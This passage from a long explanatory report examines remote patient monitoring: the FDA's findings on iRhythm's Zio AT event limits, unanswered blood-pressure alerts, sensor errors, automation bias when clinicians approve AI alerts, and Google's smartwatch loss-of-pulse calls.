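An allowance of 500 events over 14 days is about 36 a day. A patient with 100 detected events a day would use it up in five days and spend the other nine without automatic warnings. The limit therefore most affects patients whose devices detect the most events, including those with the most frequent arrhythmias. False detections presumably use up the allowance too.

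After inspecting iRhythm's plant in California, the FDA (2022) listed 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that doctors didn't learn of during monitoring because of the limit on automatic events. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Another patient's doctor had asked to be told immediately about the rhythms involved, but heard about them eight days after the patient died.

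Patients had no way of noticing when the device stopped sending automatic events. It gave no sign, and according to their manual, a patch and wireless unit that are working properly "do not flash or make noise".

#### Incomplete registration

If a patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm's system collected the heart data but nobody could read it. FDA's letter says that the company had known about this since 2017, and the inspectors confirmed 39 examples. In some of these cases, the system already had the patient's information but held back the reports because billing or insurance details were missing.

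A doctor who had asked for immediate notification might reasonably have assumed that monitoring was under way, because the patient was wearing the patch and it was working.

#### The company's reply

iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was part of the design and not a fault. It said that it notified the clinic as a patient approached the limit and offered to replace the patch. FDA answered that a limit meant for rare cases becomes a fault when patients reach it more often than expected, and that doctors need to know about it in advance. On registration, iRhythm said that Medicare's billing rules for testing facilities required the information. FDA replied that this did nothing for a patient whose data nobody could read.

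FDA and iRhythm also disagreed about the device's purpose. FDA had cleared it for patients who didn't need real-time monitoring, but iRhythm's marketing described "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients". Doctors who relied on that description would have been too reassured when they heard nothing.

iRhythm acted on some of the findings. In September 2022 it began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring couldn't start before registration was complete. It also searched 999,328 past complaints and sent FDA 13 reports of possible harm or malfunction, though FDA found two more complaints that the company should have reported. iRhythm told MassDevice that it took the matter "very seriously" and would do more.

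FDA cleared two sets of changes to iRhythm's device in October 2024. FDA (2024) first approved the sale of a version that iRhythm had already modified since the device's 2017 clearance. Nine days later, FDA (2024) cleared further changes, which iRhythm (2024) says were intended to address the concerns in the warning letter. FDA cleared the device as equivalent to its earlier version, without any clinical testing, and the published summary doesn't mention the transmission limit, so the clearance isn't evidence that fewer warnings now go missing.

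iRhythm's *Zio AT® Safety Information* still gives limits of 100 and 500 events and warns that incomplete registration delays notifications. But it now states these limits openly, and says that staff contact both the doctor's office and the patient when a limit is near, so that they can send another device. That is a real improvement, provided that staff get through and the new patch arrives in time. MedTech Dive reports that iRhythm also increased its quality and regulatory staff from 20 to more than 100 in two years.

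### What the two cases show about AI

Philips's software had an analysis step switched off, while iRhythm's device had reached a numerical limit or its system had not yet received a form. Neither case shows an AI system misjudging a patient, and a cardiologist reading the events instead wouldn't have received the missing ones either.

The Zio AT deaths don't prove that a faster warning would have saved anyone. The patient whose doctor heard eight days late had ventricular tachycardia and then ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping and death can follow within minutes. A message to a clinic might have come too late unless the tachycardia began well before the fibrillation, and FDA gives no timings. The inspectors called the device a contributing factor, but the observations on their form aren't a final FDA decision.

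The Zio AT's final report covered the whole recording, so a doctor could see that a serious episode had occurred without a call. Customers had also been complaining since at least 2019. In the Philips case, the events could be missing from the reports too, which left the clinic with no record to check for missed warnings.

### Alerts that reach a clinic and go no further

A clinician may not respond to an alert that reaches their inbox. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022) traced 552 alerts at a family practice in Philadelphia between May 2018 and August 2019.

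The patients all had high blood pressure and texted in their home readings three times a week. Study staff sent the practice a message in the patient's electronic record if at least three of the last ten readings were above target, or if a single reading reached 180 systolic or 110 diastolic. The message included five to ten recent readings so clinicians could see the trend. The clinicians had no instructions on how to respond.

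Two doctors later read the records to find out what had happened.

| What the records showed | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician acted | 343 | 62% |
| No change, with a written reason | 13 | 2% |
| No change, but the reviewers could infer a reason | 106 | 19% |
| No change, and no reason that the reviewers could find | 90 | 16% |

The clinicians' actions included reviewing the patient's drugs, arranging an appointment and, in response to 96 alerts, changing the medication. In response to 21 alerts, a clinician rang but couldn't reach the patient. The average time to a recorded action was 3.2 days, with a standard deviation of 5.6 days, so some responses took far longer.

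#### When doing nothing was reasonable

Many of the 209 alerts that led to no change probably didn't require one. Sometimes the patient's blood pressure had been normal at a recent visit, or an appointment was coming up. In other cases the readings were close to the target, were already falling, or followed a change of medication that hadn't had time to work. An extra call might have achieved nothing, and adding a drug too soon could have pushed the patient's blood pressure too low.

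The reviewers were generous, however, and accepted a reason for inaction even when only one of them could see it. Even so, 90 alerts remained unexplained, affecting 51 of the 162 patients. In some of these cases, there may have been good reasons for inaction that nobody wrote down.

For 130 of the 209 alerts, the record contained no response, and Lee and colleagues couldn't confirm that anyone had opened them. A clinician may have read an alert and decided, rightly or wrongly, to wait, or the warning may have reached no one. The record looks the same in both cases. A short note such as "normal in clinic last week" would show that someone had read the alert, but clinicians recorded a reason for only 13 of the alerts they didn't act on.

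#### Fatigue, ownership and empty desks

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from receiving many alerts that need no action. If one alert in 11 is real, a nurse who dismisses alerts without reading them will be right 10 times out of 11. Each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier. She may never learn that she dismissed a real alert, because the patient may go to a different hospital or see a doctor weeks later.

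Lee and colleagues mention fatigue as a known problem with electronic records, but their study didn't measure it. The trial produced only about eight alerts a week for a practice with 28 doctors and nurse practitioners, too few to have overwhelmed anyone on their own. But the alerts competed with everything else in the clinicians' inboxes, so fatigue may account for some of the 90 unexplained cases.

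An AI system could reduce the number of alerts people have to read by removing those with an obvious explanation, such as a change of medication the week before. Lee and colleagues suggest that alerts should at least take account of trends and recent treatment, and that machine learning might improve them.

Alerts can also go unanswered without any fatigue if it's unclear who is responsible for them. In the first half of the trial, alerts went to the patient's own clinician. After clinicians complained, the researchers sent the alerts to a shared pool of nurses instead. An individual clinician may be on holiday, while nurses in a pool may each assume that someone else has dealt with the alert. The published results combine both halves of the trial, so they don't show which arrangement worked better.

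At night and at weekends, an alert may be clearly assigned to someone who isn't at work, so it waits even though nobody has misjudged or ignored it. This happened with the man whose high blood sugar one weekend led to a call on Monday. The same delay would make an alert about a dangerous heart rhythm almost useless.

### When the reading itself is wrong

A false reading can mislead both a clinician and an AI system, even if they respond to it sensibly. Pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin, can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Suppose a patient's true oxygen level is 91% but the device reports 95%. A rule that raises an alert below 94% won't trigger, and a nurse who sees the same reading has no reason to call her.

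Comparing a reading with the patient's past readings will show a fall if the oximeter's error stays about the same, but it won't show that the level was low from the start. Asking about symptoms is a better safeguard, because patients can report breathlessness whatever the oximeter shows. But a nurse who asks only when an abnormal reading prompts her to phone will miss the patients whose readings look normal.

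Abbott warned in 2024 that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could read too high, and in 2025 that others could read too low. A false high could lead a patient or clinic to increase the insulin dose, which might cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar, and a false low could lead them to reduce the dose when the patient needs more. Stanford's TIDE would move a patient with a falsely low reading up the list and might hide someone whose glucose was really too high.

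Some errors come from how people use the device. After 65 of the Philadelphia alerts, clinicians reviewed how the patient was taking the measurement. This is a sensible first step, because a badly placed cuff can trigger an alert when blood pressure is normal. A nurse can ask for a repeat reading during the call, and software could prompt the patient for one before anyone calls.

A device can also carry data from the wrong person. iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned Zio AT devices and found in April 2022 that it hadn't fully erased a previous patient's data from one of them. FDA inspectors noted that leftover events might use up the new patient's transmission allowance. The company later found in tests that the data used to detect arrhythmias wouldn't carry over, and it switched to new boards while it corrected the process.

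### One fault or many lapses

The Philips service used one copy of its software for all 41,282 customers, so a single wrong setting could affect any of them. The Philadelphia lapses came from many decisions by different people. Even when these two kinds of failure lose the same share of warnings, they can put patients at very different levels of risk.

Suppose two services each monitor 10,000 patients, each patient needs three warnings, and both services lose 1% of the warnings. In the first service, people overlook warnings independently, so the chance that a patient gets none of the three is one in a million. In the second, a software fault blocks every warning for 1% of patients, so about 100 people get no warning.

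Human lapses aren't fully independent either. In Philadelphia, 57 patients had at least two alerts that led to no change. A clinician may repeatedly underestimate the same patient, or a whole clinic may neglect its inbox during a busy month. But a different nurse may notice the problem, or it may be caught at an ordinary appointment, whereas software with a wrong setting repeats the mistake until someone corrects it.

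Once someone finds it, the software fault is easier to fix than the 90 unexplained responses to blood-pressure alerts. Philips could correct the setting centrally, list the affected patients and reprocess their recordings. No single change would correct the 90 responses, and two doctors had to read 162 patient records to find them.

An AI system that sorts readings for many clinics would have the same weakness as Philips's software, and the same advantage for repairs. Testing how it sorts old readings wouldn't reveal a break in the live service, so it would need other checks.

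| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Send known abnormal recordings through the live service every day and confirm that a clinic receives the alerts | A disabled step or broken connection |
| Count the events received, and account for each as reviewed or deliberately discarded | Events that nobody routed to a person |
| Compare serious findings in final reports with the notifications sent during monitoring | Warnings stopped by a transmission limit |
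| Send an alert to a second person if nobody has responded within a set time | Unread alerts, absent staff and unclear ownership |
| Have a clinician review a sample of dismissed alerts and unflagged readings | Errors of judgement by staff or software |
| Compare some sensor readings with a more reliable measurement, in patients with different skin tones | Faulty or biased sensors |

The daily test would have to include each type of event that can take a different route through the software. A test with atrial fibrillation alone might pass even if reports of another rhythm were being lost. The daily test also wouldn't reveal the Zio AT's limit, because a new test device would have its full allowance.

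Someone also has to act on the results. iRhythm's system automatically created a ticket when a wireless unit had been out of contact for four or 24 hours, but the company told FDA that it didn't evaluate these tickets as complaints because it didn't consider them a problem. TIM-HF2's rule of contacting patients whose daily readings didn't arrive would catch a flat battery or a lost connection. It wouldn't have caught the Philips fault, because the recordings arrived and the events went missing afterwards.

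## Does a clinician's approval make the AI's decision safer?

The usual compromise is to let the AI propose calling the patient and have a clinician decide. AHRQ suggests a version of this for wearable sensors, in which software monitors the patient continuously and alerts the clinician when it finds something new to act on.

iLive Connect, an Indian service for patients at home, already works like this. According to NDTV's *New AI System Enables 24x7 Home Health Monitoring By Doctors*, software analyses data from a patch and a wristband, and doctors at a command centre are on duty around the clock to respond. The developers report 76% fewer repeat hospital admissions among 410 patients. But that figure comes from their own ten-week observational study, which doesn't separate the doctors' contribution from the software's.

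A clinician who must approve the AI's calls to patients can stop necessary calls as well as needless ones, so the effect on patients depends on how often she stops each kind.

### Both must agree, or either can call

In Kim and colleagues' leave-one-out comparison, Sentinel found 90.9% of actionable readings and the individual clinicians found 69.5%. Suppose a patient gets a call only if Sentinel flags the reading and a clinician, judging separately, agrees. The share of actionable readings that lead to a call is then

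0.909 × 0.695 ≈ 0.63.

If either of them can trigger the call, a patient misses out only when both overlook the reading:

1 − (0.091 × 0.305) ≈ 0.97.

To estimate the false alarms, suppose that clinicians flag harmless readings as often as Sentinel did, 14.3% of the time.

| Who can trigger a call | Actionable readings that lead to a call | Other readings that lead to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel alone | 90.9% | 14.3% |
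| Clinician alone | 69.5% | 14.3% (assumed) |
| Both must agree | 63% | 2% |
| Either is enough | 97% | 27% |

For every 1,000 readings like those in the study, requiring a clinician's approval would prevent about 95 of Sentinel's needless calls, but also about 62 of its necessary ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a necessary call is less than about 1.5 times as bad as making a needless one.

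Letting either the clinician or Sentinel trigger a call would catch about 14 more actionable readings than Sentinel alone, but lead to 95 more needless calls. This makes sense if a missed actionable reading is more than about seven times as bad as a needless call. But it requires a clinician to look at all 1,000 readings, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

These calculations assume that Sentinel and the clinician make their errors independently, so the clinician is no more likely to miss a reading that Sentinel has missed than any other. But some readings are probably hard for both. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, the share of actionable readings found would rise from 63% to 69.5% when both must agree, and fall from 97% to 90.9% when either is enough. Even then, if both had to agree, the two would find no more actionable readings than the clinician finds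 alone.

#### A clinician who reads the AI's reasoning

Most approval screens show the clinician the AI's conclusion, and often an explanation based on selected facts that support it. Her judgement is then no longer independent, and she is more likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong.

This would save many of the necessary calls counted as lost in the 63% figure. But she would also approve more of the needless ones, and an approval step can improve accuracy only by stopping those. If she approved every flag, the result would be the same as with Sentinel alone, except that each call would wait for her approval.

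Approval therefore helps only if the clinician can tell the AI's true alerts from its false ones. If a missed reading is 20 times as bad as a needless call, she must prevent more than 20 needless calls for each necessary call she blocks to do more good than harm. Sentinel's main test produced 92 true alerts and 52 false ones. A clinician who rejected all 52 false alerts would still do more harm than good if she also rejected three of the true ones.

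### The readings nobody is asked to approve

A clinician who approves or rejects flagged readings doesn't see the ones the AI cleared. Sentinel cleared 323 readings in the main test, and a majority of the clinicians considered 12 of them (3.7%) actionable. A clinician who judged every flagged reading correctly could remove all 52 false alarms and would still miss those 12.

The remedy is to have clinicians check a random sample of cleared readings. If 3.7% are wrongly cleared, the chance that 100 audited readings include at least one error is

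1 − 0.963¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

On average, the sample would contain between three and four errors. At the speeds of the clinicians in the study, reading 100 items would take 12 to 47 minutes, though a careful audit should take longer.

The auditors will miss some errors too. If they recognised only 69.5% of the actionable readings, their chance of finding at least one error would fall to about 93%. An ordinary day's readings may also contain fewer errors than the test set, which had an unusually large share of urgent readings. If only 1% were wrongly cleared, an audit of 100 readings would include at least one error about 63% of the time.

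An audit of 100 readings can show that errors occur, but it measures their rate poorly. Finding four errors is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. The audit is even worse at finding rare emergencies. If one cleared reading in 1,000 were an emergency, an audit of 100 would have only a 10% chance of including one, and a clinic would need to audit about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%.

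The result also depends on who does the auditing. When Kim and colleagues rescored Sentinel against the most cautious of three clinicians' grades for each reading, its sensitivity was 80.0% and its specificity was 92.0%. Those figures imply that about 35 of the 334 cleared readings, or roughly 10%, had been rated actionable by at least one clinician. Two auditors should therefore grade each reading separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

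Mixing the cleared readings with flagged ones and hiding the AI's ratings would help, because an auditor who knows that the AI cleared a reading may check it less carefully. The audit should also happen the same day, because finding an error a month later helps the clinic understand the software but is too late for the patient who should have been called.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

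Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. The experiments below mostly used written cases or images, so they measure how doctors respond to AI advice in general, not how nurses respond to an alert about a patient's weight.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

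Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

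The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The paper attributes the difference to automation bias. But both groups had access to AI, and the second group had good advice on fewer cases, so some of the difference may come from missing that help rather than from being misled by wrong answers.

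A comparison with doctors who had no AI would separate the two. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. So the harm is probably real, though it may be smaller than 14 points.

#### Persuasive evidence

Sentinel gives its reasons and cites data from the patient's record, which should make its decisions easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how such evidence affects doctors' judgement. They gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

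Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. Still, committing to an answer before seeing CORA's didn't always stop doctors from giving up a right answer.

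The paper's AI system, CORA, was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. They caught 31 of its errors but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it had been right, losing about two correct answers for each mistake they caught. A nurse who approved alerts with the same results would make the service much worse, unless needless calls were more harmful than missed ones.

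#### Who answers first

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested an AI model with 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, wrong advice with a fluent explanation cut the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

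The doctors resisted less when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. Most approval systems also show the recommendation first, since an alert is itself a recommendation.

A randomised trial of 70 American doctors seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others answered first and then revised their answers.

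| How the doctors worked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group did better than the AI working alone, but only 30 of the AI's answers were graded, so the trial could have been too small to detect a modest difference. The "ordinary resources" score comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI.

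The two studies are compatible. If the AI is usually right, doctors who see its answer first score better on average because they defer to it more often. But that deference also makes them less likely to notice when it is wrong. A clinic that wants a check on the AI should therefore have doctors judge before seeing its answer, even if this slightly lowers the average score.

A clinician's answer can also influence the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, and 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. If a clinic shows Sentinel the nurse's opinion first, Sentinel's agreement may not be an independent second opinion.

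#### When checking works

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who assessed a case themselves and then consulted the AI improved their most important decisions in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. An AI system can evidently help catch a clinician's mistakes, even if clinicians are less reliable at catching the AI's.

Specialists who examine the evidence themselves may do better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 of these errors met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, since they may have got some wrong anyway. But they had a great advantage over a nurse with an alert, because they could check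 the tissue to see whether the AI's answer fitted.

Better warnings about the AI's reliability can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 doctors trained in using AI, again with errors planted in three of six recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

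That is a promising result for a cheap addition. In a real clinic, though, the other models might make the same mistakes as the first, and a green light on a wrong answer could make it even more persuasive. Far fewer than half the answers would be wrong, so a nurse who had seen hundreds of green lights might also stop paying attention to them.

### Nurses who screen hospital warnings

Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, uses software called Advance Alert Monitor to warn that a hospital patient may be about to deteriorate. Nurses working remotely screen each warning before ward staff hear of it, so that ward staff don't have to deal with every false alarm.

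This is close to what a home monitoring centre would do. The remote nurse hasn't met the patient, must judge the warning from the record, and is trying to protect her colleagues' time. The programme shows how a health service can give the screening to people whose main job it is, instead of adding alerts to a busy clinician's inbox.

But checking a warning is much easier in a hospital. If the remote nurse is unsure, someone can reach the patient within minutes, examine her and repeat the measurement. At home, the patient may not answer the phone, and the reading may come from a badly placed cuff. Hospital patients are also more likely to deteriorate on a given day, so a larger share of the same system's warnings would be true there.

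A wrongly dismissed warning is also more dangerous at home than in hospital. Ward staff will see an inpatient again within hours whatever the software does, while a patient at home may not see a clinician for weeks.

Even in hospitals, the benefit of automated warnings is uncertain. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of monitoring outside intensive care, found 12 studies that measured deaths. Survival improved in five and didn't change significantly in seven. These studies tested whole programmes, so they can't show what a nurse's screening adds. Measuring that would take a trial in which some warnings went to a nurse for screening first and others went straight to the ward.

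### Handing uncertain readings to a person

A clinic could let the AI decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a clinician, instead of asking a clinician to approve every flag. AccuRhythm AI, the filter for heart recordings, does a simple version of this.

The simplest method is to set two limits on the AI's estimate of risk. Below the lower limit it clears the reading, above the upper limit it recommends a call, and anything in between goes to a nurse. But a reading that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for her. Handing it over is worthwhile only if

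(AI's chance of error − nurse's chance of error) × harm of an error > cost of the nurse's review.

Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong about a reading, the nurse has a 6% chance, and an error is 20 times as bad as a needless call. Handing the decision to the nurse prevents, on average, harm equal to 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 of a needless call, so it makes sense if her review is less of a burden than that. If she has a 12% chance of being wrong, the patient is better off if the AI decides.

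Researchers can train a system to account for human error when it decides which cases to hand to a person. During training, the system is penalized for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it hands over, with an added penalty for each review. It therefore learns to be most accurate on the cases where people make the most errors. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which a system trained this way learned when to defer to pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes.

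To train a system like this for home monitoring, a clinic would need many readings that both nurses and the AI had judged, and a reliable record of who was right. Kim and colleagues' data don't include outcomes, so a system trained on them would learn when clinicians disagree with the AI but not when the AI is wrong.

In the meantime, a clinic could use a cruder signal: whether Sentinel's ratings vary when it is run several times on the same reading. In Sentinel's consistency test, five runs gave varying ratings for 17 of the 100 readings. The clinic could send such readings to a nurse and accept Sentinel's ratings for the rest. Five runs would cost about $1.60 per reading. Before a clinic used this method, someone would have to check that Sentinel is wrong more often when its ratings vary.

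No handover rule will catch an error the AI makes confidently. If an oximeter reads too high, every run of the AI may clear the patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends checking data quality first and having the AI abstain explicitly when it gets an input it wasn't built for. The random audit would still be necessary, because it includes readings the AI was sure about.

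### What a real review needs

A clinician needs enough time to disagree with the AI. In the main test, Sentinel raised 308 flags per 1,000 readings. Approving that many would take about 36 minutes at the fastest doctor's speed of 7 seconds each, and more than ten hours at two minutes each.

Clinicians are more likely to defer to an AI when they are rushed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If a screen showed the patient's last ten weights beside the AI's claim of a sudden gain, a nurse could check the claim in seconds.

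She also needs information that didn't come through the AI. She could record her own judgement before seeing its rating, at least for a sample of readings, but the patient is usually the best independent source. A nurse who rings to ask about breathlessness, missed tablets and the heavier dressing gown will learn things that aren't in the record.

It is often a mistake to require a clinician's approval before calling a patient about a sensor alert. The call is a good way to find out whether the alert was right, and an unnecessary one takes perhaps ten minutes. Requiring approval makes least sense in a possible emergency, when the patient should hear from someone within an hour and waiting for a signature could use up much of that time. Approval is far more useful before a change of treatment, where a wrong decision can injure the patient.

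Whoever reviews an alert must also be free to overrule it. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and classed 26.8% as over-trusting AI and 32.2% as resisting it. The resistant nurses felt least able to speak up safely in their teams, and alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to their intention to override. The survey measured intentions at a single time, so it can't establish what caused them. But a clinic has to guard against both over-trust and resistance, and requiring nurses to justify every rejection but no approvals would encourage over-trust.

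Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so the clinic can count the errors the clinician corrected and the right answers she abandoned. For home monitoring, the record should also include what the patient said on the phone and whether she went into hospital in the following weeks.

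Real errors may be too rare for a nurse to learn from them quickly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests training exercises with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. A monitoring centre could run these exercises on old sensor readings, planting both false alarms and wrongly cleared patients. If its nurses approved most of the planted errors, the centre would know that their approval added very little safety.

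## When may software contact a patient without a clinician?

Software already contacts people about their sensor data without a clinician's approval. At the extreme, a smartwatch calls emergency services when it can't detect its wearer's pulse.

### A watch that calls for help

Google's Loss of Pulse Detection runs on the Pixel Watch 3 and 4, and people can use it without a prescription. The FDA cleared it in February 2025 (Shi, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*).

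The argument for contacting a patient without a clinician is that there is no time to consult one. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) reports that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Between half and three quarters of people whose hearts stop outside hospital have nobody with them to call for help.

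The watch goes through six steps:

1. It shines green light into the skin and measures how the reflection changes with each heartbeat. If that pulse signal suddenly drops and the arm is still, the next step begins.
2. A trained model uses the light and movement data to estimate the probability that the pulse has stopped.
3. The watch switches on further lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse.
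4. If it still finds none, it vibrates and asks whether the wearer is all right. A tap, a movement or a detectable pulse cancels the alert.
5. After about 15 seconds, it sounds a loud alarm and starts a 20-second countdown. Moving the wrist no longer cancels the alert, so the wearer has to tap the screen.
6. If nobody taps, the watch tries to call the emergency services. An automated message gives the location and explains that the watch found no pulse and got no response.

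The developers couldn't wait for enough wearers to have a cardiac arrest, so they first recorded patients whose doctors briefly stopped their hearts to test an implanted defibrillator. The signal at the wrist looked much the same when a tourniquet cut off the blood supply to a healthy person's arm, which gave the developers a safe way to collect more data.

The watch detected 67% of simulated arrests (95% confidence interval 64 to 70%), according to *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* gives a range of 53 to 72% and notes that the people in these tests were healthy volunteers and stunt performers. Someone whose heart has actually stopped may gasp or jerk, and at the fourth step the watch treats movement as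 a sign that the wearer is fine.

Evidence from real cardiac arrests is only beginning to appear. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyclist whose wristband sensors registered the loss of pulse within seconds. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smartwatch detected a spontaneous arrest at the end of a patient's life. These single cases show that detection is possible, but not how often it works.

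Missing a third of cardiac arrests would be unacceptable in software that replaced a nurse, but it is easier to accept in a watch worn by someone who would otherwise have no help, as long as she doesn't rely on it.

#### How many of the calls would be real?

The watch placed one unintended call in 21.67 years of total wearing time. That sounds rare, but so is cardiac arrest, with 50 to 100 cases a year per 100,000 people. If 100,000 people wore the watch all year and it detected 67% of their arrests, it would place about 34 to 67 true calls. It would also place

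100,000 / 21.67 ≈ 4,600

unintended ones, so only about 1% of its calls would be real.

The estimate is very rough because it is based on a single unintended call. By a standard statistical method, the true rate could be anywhere from one every four years to one every 850 years. At the lowest rate, roughly a quarter to a third of the calls would be real.

However, this estimate of true calls is probably too high. Google tells people not to use the feature if they are under 22 or if a health professional has identified them as at high risk of sudden cardiac death, for example because of coronary artery disease or heart muscle disease. The remaining wearers would have cardiac arrests less often than the general population. Many heart failure patients have one of these conditions, so the feature isn't meant for the people monitoring programmes usually follow.

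Would so many unintended calls be worth it? In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive an arrest that someone witnesses, compared with 4% when nobody does. Shah and Sunshine calculate that turning about six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save one life. Since the watch detects only two thirds of arrests, the number rises to

1 / (0.67 × 0.16) ≈ 9.

Even nine is optimistic, because a watch can phone for help but can't start chest compressions as a bystander can. If survival did rise by the full 16 percentage points for every detected arrest, there would still be about 430 to 860 unintended calls for each life saved.

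Most people would probably accept several hundred short phone calls to save a life, but they might not accept several hundred ambulances, since each one could delay help for someone else. The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German emergency-care charity, has warned that false calls from smartwatch fall detectors already tie up emergency services, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*. The foundation nevertheless welcomed the Pixel Watch 3's pulse feature.

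The check-ins prevent most of the false calls. In one study, the watch started 16 check-ins, and responsive wearers cancelled 15 of them. At that ratio, a watch without check-ins would place about 16 times as many unintended calls.

In many countries, a trained operator then decides whether to send an ambulance. The watch acts without a clinician, but the wearer can stop it beforehand, and a person takes over as soon as the call connects. The call may not connect if the phone has a weak signal or is already in use. The feature works in only 16 countries and turns off when the wearer travels elsewhere.

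### Messages that leave the next step to the wearer

An irregular-rhythm notification does much less. The watch displays a message that the wearer's pulse may show atrial fibrillation, with a suggestion that she talk to a healthcare provider. It doesn't contact anyone else, and if she ignores the message, nothing more happens.

Atrial fibrillation usually leaves time to arrange a proper heart tracing, so a delay of a few days is less serious than in a cardiac arrest. But the notification may do little for someone who has no doctor or doesn't understand it. A clinic that already monitors the patient could do better by having a nurse ring her, ask about her symptoms and check her medicines.

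Researchers have also used wearable data to prompt tests for infection. *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm* describes a randomised trial of 17,825 people, who wore a bracelet and reported their symptoms daily in an app. Each participant spent one period of the trial with alerts based on both the bracelet data and the symptoms, and another with alerts based only on the symptoms. When participants received an alert, the app asked them to get tested for COVID-19.

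The alerts that used the bracelet came significantly earlier, which is useful for a virus that people can spread before they feel ill. But earlier alerts aren't necessarily more accurate, because an algorithm can be early just by sending alerts more often.

### When acting alone makes sense

These systems work without a clinician for different reasons. Cardiac arrest leaves no time to consult one. A rhythm notification contains a single fixed message, so the software can't generate bad advice. A virus alert leads to a cheap test, which can show that the alert was wrong before anyone starts treatment.

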